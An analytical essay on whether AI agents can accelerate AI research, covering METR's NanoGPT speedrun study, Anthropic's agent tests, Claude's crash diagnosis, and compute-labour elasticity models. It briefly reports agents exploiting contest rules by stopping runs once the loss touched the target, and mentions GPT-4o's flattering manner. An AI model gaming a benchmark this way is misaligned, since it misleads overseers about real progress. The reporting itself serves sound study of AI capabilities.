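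KernelEvolve is better evidence about whether AI tools can use a company's private knowledge. Public models have not learned how to program Meta's chips, so KernelEvolve looks up the details in a database and adds them to the model's prompt. This works well when the company has written the information down and a test can quickly check whether a kernel is correct and fast. A fault that appears only after three weeks on a large cluster is harder to document, and the agent cannot repeat a three-week test hundreds of times.

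### The 52x result and the crashing jobs

Gains have been much larger in Anthropic's test of training code, where Claude's speed-up of a small program rose from about 3x to about 52x in under a year. All the agents started from the same program, so the comparison is good evidence that agents have become much better at finding and removing waste.

A frontier run is unlikely to see a 52x gain, because a program that already uses 40% of a chip's capacity can become at most 2.5 times as fast if it does the same calculation. A 52x gain is possible only if the original program used less than 1/52, or about 1.9%, of the chip's capacity, or if Claude also found a way to do fewer calculations. Simple programs can easily be this wasteful, since they may leave the chip idle while they load data or send it many tiny operations one at a time.

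The small program is also easy to test. Claude can change it, time it, check that it still works and try again. On a large cluster, each attempt costs much more, and a short check cannot show whether the finished model will be as good. The test is better evidence of how quickly an agent could search for the remaining gains than of how large those gains are.

Claude's two-hour diagnosis of crashing training jobs is closer to real infrastructure work because it took place on a live cluster. If a similar fault stopped a 90-day run, finding it in two hours instead of two or three days would save time equal to roughly 2% to 3% of the run. That is more than AlphaEvolve's kernel saved, though it would not improve utilisation.

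But it helped that the crashes began after an upgrade, which narrowed the search, and that Claude could reproduce them reliably. Each time it changed a setting, it could see whether the job still crashed. Silent data corruption produces no such clear signal. Anthropic also chose this example to illustrate what Claude can do, so it doesn't show how often Claude succeeds with difficult faults.

Specialised tools are also very good at some of this work. Meta's diagnostic program checks a stalled job in under five seconds by working out which chips the others are waiting for. When Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures across dozens of jobs, the program found the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. A coding agent would add little when such a program works, but it could be more useful for writing the program or investigating a new kind of fault that the program does not recognise.

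### Does growing complexity cancel the gains?

Lambert thinks AI development will keep getting harder as the systems around the models grow. He writes in *Thoughts on The Curve* (Interconnects, October 2025) that models once needed little more than their parameters but now also need tools, complicated serving software and products. He expects many small difficulties to add up and, along with the rising cost of compute, slow progress. He thinks engineers with AI will get far more done, but overall progress will still look closer to a straight line than an explosion.

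He repeated the argument in March 2026 in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, calling the effect a "complexity brake". He also argues that adding more agents and compute to a problem leads to more wasted and repeated work.

A system's complexity can grow faster than its number of components. Ten components can interact in 45 pairs and 20 can interact in 190, so doubling the components roughly quadruples the number of places where one could interfere with another. Good design can keep most components separate, but this is difficult in distributed training because one slow or faulty chip can hold up all the others.

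A reader of Lambert's October article replied in a comment that if AI is particularly good at the hard grind of engineering and infrastructure, it should also be good at handling the extra complexity. The main limits on progress would then be good ideas and compute. The crash diagnosis and Claude's 800 fixes for Anthropic's API errors support this reply. Lambert himself expects that by 2028 or 2029, engineers with AI will be able to test any idea that scientists at frontier companies suggest, although many complicated system problems will still need some human oversight.

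Meta's move from 32,000 to 100,000 chips shows how much training software matters. At 96% effective training time, 32,000 chips do as much work as about 31,000 that never stop. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips with the old software would do the work of 44,000, so Meta would have three times as many chips but only 1.4 times as much training. With the new software, the same cluster does the work of 80,000, or 2.6 times as much as the smaller one.

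The example supports Lambert's point that growth creates new problems, since the old software had worked well at the smaller size. It also shows that engineering can mostly solve such a problem. If agents do more of this engineering, companies may be able to use larger clusters sooner. But some of the agents' work will only keep progress from slowing, so engineers could become several times as productive without new models arriving several times as fast.

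## What limits AI tools in algorithmic research?

Algorithmic research looks for methods that need fewer calculations, so the ceiling on chip utilisation does not limit it. AI tools already contribute when someone gives them a goal and a score they can easily check. They have done much worse when they had to decide what evidence would answer a question, or recognise that an approach had failed.

### Where better methods come from

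Some improvements change a model's architecture, the way its network is arranged. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks, which reduces computation. Other improvements change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into new parameter values. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists about ten such changes in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 of these sub-networks and uses eight for each token. Kimi K2's optimiser, a version of Muon, kept training stable over 15.5 trillion tokens. Developers also gain from better data and many small adjustments to settings.

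In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency ranging from 1.1x to 300x a year. His best guess is about 10x, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. The estimates are poor because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and because models soon reach top marks on the tests researchers use to compare them.

At 10x a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the two models' designs, which do not look that different. He thinks better data explains part of the discrepancy, and methods that help only at large scale explain another part.

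Beren Millidge makes the strongest claim for data, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025. Their architectures and training methods are nearly the same, but Qwen3 is far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers gave it huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tasks people care about. Millidge bases his view on experience in the field and admits that he presents no detailed evidence. He proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

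*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small experiment. The researchers took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both improved compute efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, which is less than the product of the two separate gains.

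The result supports Millidge, but only for small models and only for pretraining. Small models have little capacity and benefit most from careful filtering, while large models can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Many architecture changes since 2019 also made bigger training runs possible, a benefit this experiment could not measure. Filtering only selects from existing text, so its gains must eventually run out. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

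If data matters this much, how much agents can help depends on how much of the data work they can automate. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks automated researchers could do much of it by running ablations. Nathan Lambert thinks data work is much harder to automate.

### Lambert's case that research is messy

Writing on Interconnects in April 2025, Lambert describes researchers who explore the data, build intuitions and sometimes launch a big training run on little more than a hunch. Agents are heading towards fast trial and error on narrow signals, such as the loss or a test score. Lambert agrees that this makes models a bit better, but he doubts that it would have led anyone to train GPT-3 or to scale up reinforcement learning until it produced o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

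His example comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models he helped build. The team found that a small synthetic dataset meant to teach the model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and says no one could have reached it by optimizing for a score.

An agent that checked every new dataset against a broad set of tests would have seen the improvement in mathematics, and it could try more datasets than a person could. An agent told to raise the instruction-following score might have ignored the mathematics results, so the example mainly shows how a narrow goal can limit what an agent finds.

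Lambert's argument is stronger for qualities that no test captures well. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became too flattering, and Lambert doubts that an AI supervisor could monitor a model's manner. He also thinks language models are not much better than people at judging which of two answers is better. Greenblatt replies that AI 2027 applies its largest multipliers only to AI that can also do the messy work, but this leaves open how soon such AI will arrive.

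### The NanoGPT speedrun

Lambert wrote before agents could run experiments for days. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers some evidence of what agents have contributed since. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text as fast as possible. They can change the architecture, the optimiser and the rest of the training recipe, and each new record comes with its code. Muon came from this contest, and Moonshot later adopted it for Kimi K2.

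METR studied the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from Claude Code, a METR researcher sorted the records by how obvious their ideas were.

| Depth | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimiser |
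| Deep | A new idea, or a surprising use of one from another field | Storing extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expert knowledge | Increasing the batch size in three phases |
| Shallow | Using a new library or changing a setting | Upgrading PyTorch |

Shallow and moderate ideas produced about 21x of the 31x speed-up. Because successive speed-ups multiply, deeper ideas contributed a factor of about 1.5. One contributor got a 30% speed-up mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released library.

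Many of the contest's easy gains relied on difficult work done elsewhere, such as the development of FlexAttention. Agents are good at adopting libraries and adjusting settings, so they look well suited to making such gains once that work exists. METR attributes 6.7x of the total to ideas that contributors imported directly from papers and libraries, 3.0x to ideas they adapted and 1.6x to ideas they invented. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. A frontier company that already uses the best published methods has fewer ideas left to import.

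The official history credits four of the records to AI agents, each with a human co-contributor. One agent improved the distributed training code, another merged several steps of a calculation into one kernel, and a third improved the way kernels use memory. The fourth, called Station, changed the training schedule. It also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR judges all four improvements to be real but not deep.

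Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and METR points out that these four look much like a random sample of recent human records. Nobody has disclosed how much compute the agents used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed them. An agent may have learned the relevant idea from public code or a paper in its training data. The contest also starts from a model with only 124 million parameters, and changes that help it may not help a model a thousand times as large. It covers only pretraining, which is one part of AI research.

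### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain how agents could improve even well-optimised algorithms without speeding up research for good. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple. Agents can reach only the lower ones, but they pick those more cheaply. The share of apples left on the tree is:

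apples left = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term counts the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can pick.

In an invented example, agents can reach 40% of the apples (λ = 0.4). For the same money, they find those apples five times as fast as people do (r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 0.5 for each $1,000 spent).

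| Spending | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 25% | 18% |
| $4,400 | 36% | 36% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| No limit | 40% | 100% |

A company that wants the most apples for its money should spend on agents first, then switch to people once another dollar would buy as many apples from either. With these numbers, the switch comes after about $2,000. From then on, people make progress at the same proportional rate as they would have without the agents, but from a better starting point.

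The agents have therefore produced a one-time gain. Running the same agent again adds little, because it has already found most of the improvements it can find. A stronger model finds more and produces another one-time gain. In the usual models of AI-assisted research, by contrast, AI either multiplies every researcher's work or replaces researchers altogether, and progress stays faster afterwards.

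Several results up to spring 2026 are consistent with this. Karpathy let an agent experiment for about two days on the training code for a small model. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but most adjusted constants and similar settings, and he did not consider them groundbreaking research. In the speedrun, two of the agents' records brought gains of about 1.2% and 0.9%, compared with 21% for Muon. Cunningham and Shetty give only a loose estimate of the value of an agent's contribution to a leading algorithm, putting it at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

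Their model leaves out that agents also help people make discoveries, and that a human discovery can bring new ones within an agent's reach. New AI models arrive every few months, so the jumps in progress they bring could blend into a smooth and lasting acceleration. Their model also ignores the compute needed to test ideas.

Longer-term progress depends most on how many improvements there are at each level of difficulty. If each doubling of agents' time horizon lets them find improvements that more than double the time horizon of the next generation, progress will sustain itself. That requires many improvements just beyond what agents can find now. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that pretraining has relatively few easy improvements, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive. They expect more in areas such as prompting and the software around a model, where an agent can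 try things cheaply.

### How much is an agent's work worth?

In the invented example, agents and people pick the same number of apples for $4,400. METR (2026) calls this crossing point an expenditure horizon. A company would get more for its money from agents below that amount and from people above it.

To measure the horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, METR first had to estimate how much work human progress takes. Two leading contributors said that six of their records, worth a combined 9.8% speed-up, had taken about 140 hours. Both had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record from its code and discussion. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

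METR then set six AI models to work on record 78, which took about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including on experiments run on 32 chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but repeated testing did not confirm any of it. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. People had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the contest, so METR concludes that autonomous agents have had very little effect on its progress.

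The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes these two models made and would have accepted about 70% of them. Those changes accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speed-up. GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data impressed the maintainer most. Much of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less likely to help with other models. Some changes exploited the rules of the contest, for instance by stopping the run at the first check where the loss touched the target.

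The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost, as METR's own comparison shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' speed-ups are small and are the same in every row. But METR tested agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do much better than either alone. Earlier agents had also already taken some of the easy gains in record 78. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that METR did not test the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends, which should lengthen its horizon. On the other hand, a company might have trained its model on this contest, which would make the model's horizon longer here than on a new problem.

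One contributor to the speedrun contest told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Contestants commonly test their ideas on a single chip. Frontier researchers need far more compute for each serious test, so ideas may not be their bottleneck.

### Choosing the next step

In ordinary research, unlike in the speedrun, people spend much of their time deciding what to try next without a score to guide them. Anthropic tested how well Claude does this, using records of sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It chose 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

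Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. All the models faced the same moments, so this is fair evidence that the models improved.

Anthropic picked moments at which its researchers had chosen badly, so the result is not evidence that Claude has better judgement than they do. In a separate test on 127 moments at which the researchers had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, Mythos Preview's suggestions would win more often than not only if researchers made the wrong choice in more than about two thirds of their decisions. The second test also suggests that the judge was not simply favouring another Claude.

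### A whole project, with a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of a larger test, in which Claude agents ran a project from start to finish. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, an AI safety problem about whether a weaker model can reliably train a stronger one. The answer could matter if people one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

A training method can be scored by how much it closes the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong one could get 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half of the gap.

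Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in around a week, while the agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed ideas, tested them and shared findings with one another over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. In the invented example, the people would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

The agents worked far more hours than two people can in a week, so the comparison does not hold effort equal. A company would still be glad to get the result for that much agent time. The larger problem is that the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic releases. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so although the agents designed all the experiments, they always had a score showing which result was better.

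### Open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage. They obtained two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent each paper's central question and asked it to write its own publishable paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

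The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each paper, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments on chips. It did all the engineering without human help, but the authors reviewed its two papers and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The highest mark for any quality was 3 out of 4, for one paper's originality. The reviewers' main complaints were that the agent had chosen its data and experiments without good reasons and that its conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

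The agent's initial ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. It tested them on small datasets it had put together by hand or generated artificially, and treated the failures as substantial findings. In both projects it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction much after that. It asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times, and they never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its text. It finished with hours left and less than half of its model budget used. Both papers exceeded the conference's length limit.

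When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all of the same failures. Two papers are still a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were bad enough that neither problem affected the verdict, and they released the material from one project so that other experts can check.

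AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, including one at a workshop in 2025 and another at ACL, a major conference on language research. But acceptance is a noisy measure. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again by another committee. A company can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

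### Will models learn research taste?

Anthropic leaves open whether more compute and data can give models the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. If they can't, developers would need a new kind of model to get past the limit. Lambert's account of research also suggests that more compute and data may not be enough. In that case, according to Cunningham and colleagues, agents might become very good at some kinds of optimisation but not others, and the shortage of people with research taste would then hold back algorithmic progress as a whole.

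Or taste may be another skill that models lack at first and then learn. Anthropic compares it to explaining jokes or working out what another person believes, which language models used to do badly. Recent trends favour this view, though they are limited evidence. Claude's next steps improved within six months, and expenditure horizons on the speedrun rose from zero for GPT-5 to thousands of dollars for later models.

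The trends cover only small decisions, though, which are the easiest to learn. A developer can find out within hours whether an agent chose a good next experiment, and can use thousands of such cases for training. It may take years to find out whether a whole line of research was worth starting, and there are few past examples on the scale of the Transformer. None of these tests required an agent to choose an important question for itself.

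Some of the failures in the shadow evaluations, such as ignoring a length limit or leaving half the budget unused, also have little to do with taste. Developers can probably train agents to avoid these with existing methods. Abandoning an ambitious aim after ten hours, or treating a weak test as conclusive, is closer to what people mean by poor taste. Models will likely keep getting better at choosing the next experiment while people continue to choose the research programme, but there is too little evidence to say for how long.

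Agents can make up for some lack of research taste by running more trials. Suppose a good researcher needs five trials to find an improvement and an agent needs 50. In the speedrun, where a trial takes a minute and a half on eight chips, the agent may still find the improvement first. If each trial takes a week on thousands of chips, few companies could afford the extra 45 trials.

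## Does the supply of computing power for experiments cap the speed-up?

Coding agents can write the code for a thousand experiments in the time a researcher once needed for a few, but every experiment still needs chips and time to run. OpenAI describes compute as "another gating factor" in its research and thinks it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. How tightly compute limits progress depends on whether researchers with plenty of AI help can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments.

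### What an experiment costs

One of Hugging Face's small comparisons for SmolLM3 took eight H100 chips about a day and a half, or 288 chip-hours. Epoch AI puts the usual price of renting an H100 at about $2 an hour, so the comparison would cost a little under $600. A thousand such comparisons would occupy the 384 chips that trained SmolLM3 for a month and cost about $580,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

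Tests closer to the size of a frontier model cost much more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Running 70,000 chips for 120 days would take about 200 million chip-hours and cost about $400 million. A test with 1% as much compute would cost $4 million and take more than eight days on 10,000 chips. Agents could write a thousand such tests, but running them all would cost $4 billion.

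### Where the research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. Using what is known about the companies' published models, Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what works elsewhere, which would fit MiniMax's higher share but not Z.ai's. Denain and Wu think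 three companies are too few to tell whether this is the case.

All these shares are rough. The OpenAI figures come from investor documents that included projections for the last months of 2024. They also measure spending, and a dollar spent on experiments probably buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run, because chips sit idle between experiments and during debugging.

Still, the split shows that a company can't free many chips by cutting back on final runs. If OpenAI had skipped all of them in 2024, its budget for everything else would have grown by only about a ninth. Using the other $4.5 billion 10% more efficiently would have freed nearly as much. The heavy spending on exploration suggests that companies find experiments valuable, but it doesn't show that they need as many as they run.

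### Can more labour make up for fewer chips?

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity function. Here, labour includes work by both people and AI:

research output = (w × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × labour^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight w sets how much compute matters, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a fixed supply of chips eventually caps output. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and adding labour can raise output without limit. When σ is 1, the formula becomes compute^w × labour^(1−w), which also has no cap. Greenblatt's rule of thumb for the pace of AI research has this form.

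Suppose labour and compute have equal weights and both start at 1, and labour then rises tenfold while compute stays the same. With σ = 0.5, output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. The table gives the results for other values of σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labour up 10x | Labour up 100x | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No limit |
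| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | No limit |

The row for 0.83 matches an example in Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs makes software progress about 30 times as fast. So labour and compute can be complements and still allow a large speed-up. But getting even halfway to that cap would take about 14,000 times as much labour.

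The elasticity matters much less for the gains people report today. If labour triples, output grows to 1.5 times its original level with σ = 0.5 and 1.9 times with σ = 2. The disagreement is mainly about what would happen if AI multiplied research labour by ten or more.

The weights can matter as much as the elasticity. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate from AI companies' spending that compute should have a weight of about two thirds. With that weight and σ = 1, ten times as much labour would multiply output by only about 2.2, compared with 3.2 if labour and compute had equal weights.

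In practice, compute is also growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Suppose compute for experiments also triples, with equal weights on labour and compute and σ = 0.5. Tripling compute alone multiplies output by 1.5, and ten times as much labour alone multiplies it by 1.8, but the two together multiply it by 4.6. So if labour and compute are complements, coding agents are worth much more to a company whose supply of chips is growing quickly.

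### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

If researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy many more chips per researcher. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared changes in research compute per employee with changes in the ratio of wages to compute prices. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. By this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

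But researchers may learn less from each chip-hour as models grow, because an experiment that was near the frontier in 2020 is tiny now. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate based on how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, which depends on its research compute divided by its training compute. The elasticity was then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

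An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper while wages don't change, and a company starts using 100 times as much research compute per employee. The elasticity measured in compute is 2, which suggests that the company has replaced expensive people with cheap chips. But if its final models have also grown by a factor of 100, it can run only as many near-frontier experiments per employee as before. The elasticity measured in experiments is 0, because the company hasn't cut back on them even though each one costs ten times as much.

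Counting near-frontier experiments makes sense if small tests are poor guides to large models, but the data for this version are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

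The higher estimate also depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, a value that would make labour and compute weak complements. Their staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of their wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements. They also assume that AI contributed no research labour in these years, so their data can't show whether agents are better or worse than people at working with fewer chips.

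Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* said that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour but left it out of its model.

### Experiments on researchers

Ho and Whitfill think better evidence will have to come from experiments. They suggest giving researchers different compute budgets at random and measuring how much each group improves an algorithm.

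Such a trial could also vary access to agents. Half the researchers might have eight chips each and the other half 80, with agents available to half of each group. If agents raised progress by the same percentage with eight chips as with 80, the elasticity would be about 1. Labour and compute would be complements if agents helped mainly the researchers with 80 chips, and substitutes if agents helped more with eight.

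Ho and Whitfill also want researchers to test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, companies can rely on small experiments and compute is less of a bottleneck. Another proposal is to measure how much progress comes from better data instead of better algorithms. The small experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website was a later attempt at this.

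The main difficulty is that testing a method at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much. Ho and Whitfill therefore don't expect experiments to settle the whole debate. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where their article also appeared, doubted the plan was feasible and suggested studying what still prevents AI from doing particular research tasks.

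In July 2026, OpenAI cut its compute for reinforcement learning. This came close to a natural experiment, but the company published figures for chip use and not for how much its research slowed. The effect of having fewer chips would also have been hard to separate from the disruption to its teams' workflows.

### Methods that need scale

Small experiments are less useful if the best methods show their value only in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that this has often been true. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, by training both at several small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

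Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the amount of compute developers typically used for notable models in 2023. They estimate that progress since the LSTM had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3,360, which is the product of three gains.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352x |
| Dividing compute better between model size and training text | 3.7x |
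| All the other changes they counted | 2.6x |

The 3.7x gain comes from correcting a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models, so the mistake wasted a lot of compute only as models grew.

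Together, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The many smaller improvements added little, partly because their benefits overlap. In one small-scale test, multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7x, but all the changes together brought only 7.9x. If agents find hundreds of 1% improvements, the combined gain may therefore be smaller than multiplying them would suggest.

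If a company has a fixed supply of chips, its researchers may pass over a method that needs scale, because the method may look unimpressive in the small tests the company's chips allow. Even if they adopt it, they need larger training runs to get the full benefit. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) similarly concludes that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and confirm.

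Small tests can also mislead researchers about what will work at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining for GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". It also suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, although the method became very important for later models.

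Scale also makes past progress hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains ever larger models with the same mixture-of-experts design. The design's advantage over LSTMs increases with size, so its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when LSTMs are the baseline, even though the company has invented nothing new. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x. If much of the measured growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from larger training runs in this way, faster research on the same chips would speed up progress less than the historical trend suggests.

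The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the LSTM trend to more than 100,000 times the compute they had tested. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning. The study didn't test data or post-training. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale.

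Another objection is that researchers found such methods because they were looking for them. Compute budgets for notable models grew about fourfold each year, so a method that would help in a larger run was especially valuable. If compute had stopped growing in 2015, researchers might have put more effort into methods that work at any size, and they may do so if chips become scarce. We can't tell from the historical record how many methods that work at any size they would have found.

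This objection has some force, but many researchers, such as those in university groups, have never had large budgets, so they have always had good reason to look for improvements that work on a few chips. The combined gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured at small scale were still below 10x. Agents might find improvements that these researchers missed, but there is little evidence yet that large ones remain to be found.

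### Getting more from the same chips

A company can also get more research out of its existing chips by running smaller experiments, choosing them better and losing fewer to bugs. AI 2027 assumes these gains in its fivefold speed-up.

If researchers could learn as much from a test using 0.1% of a frontier run's compute as they now learn from one using 1%, they could run ten times as many tests on the same chips. Agents would first have to get better at predicting from small models how well an idea will work in large ones, perhaps by testing it at many small sizes and measuring how its benefit changes. This is hardest for methods that help only at large scale.

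Choosing better experiments helps at any scale. If better research taste raises the success rate from 1 test in 20 to 1 in 10, the company finds twice as many improvements with the same compute.

Preventing bugs is closer to what agents already do well. Denain and Wu list failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs among the reasons chips do less useful work in research than in final training. Suppose these problems waste 30% of a company's experimental compute. If agents cut the waste to 10%, useful compute rises from 70% to 90% of the total, or about 1.29 times as much. This kind of gain is limited because a company can't recover more compute than it was wasting.

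Gains from more efficient algorithms have no such obvious limit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that algorithmic improvements have historically reduced the compute required for experiments and training runs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

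Whitfill and Wu object that a company will probably use the same method to make its next model better, not just cheaper. If it trains that model with as many chips as it used before, a test with 1% of the final run's compute still takes the same number of chip-hours. The company can run twice as many experiments at the old level of ability, but no more than before near the new frontier. Efficiency gains therefore remove the bottleneck only if researchers can keep learning from models that fall further behind the best one.

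### Customers and agents want the same chips

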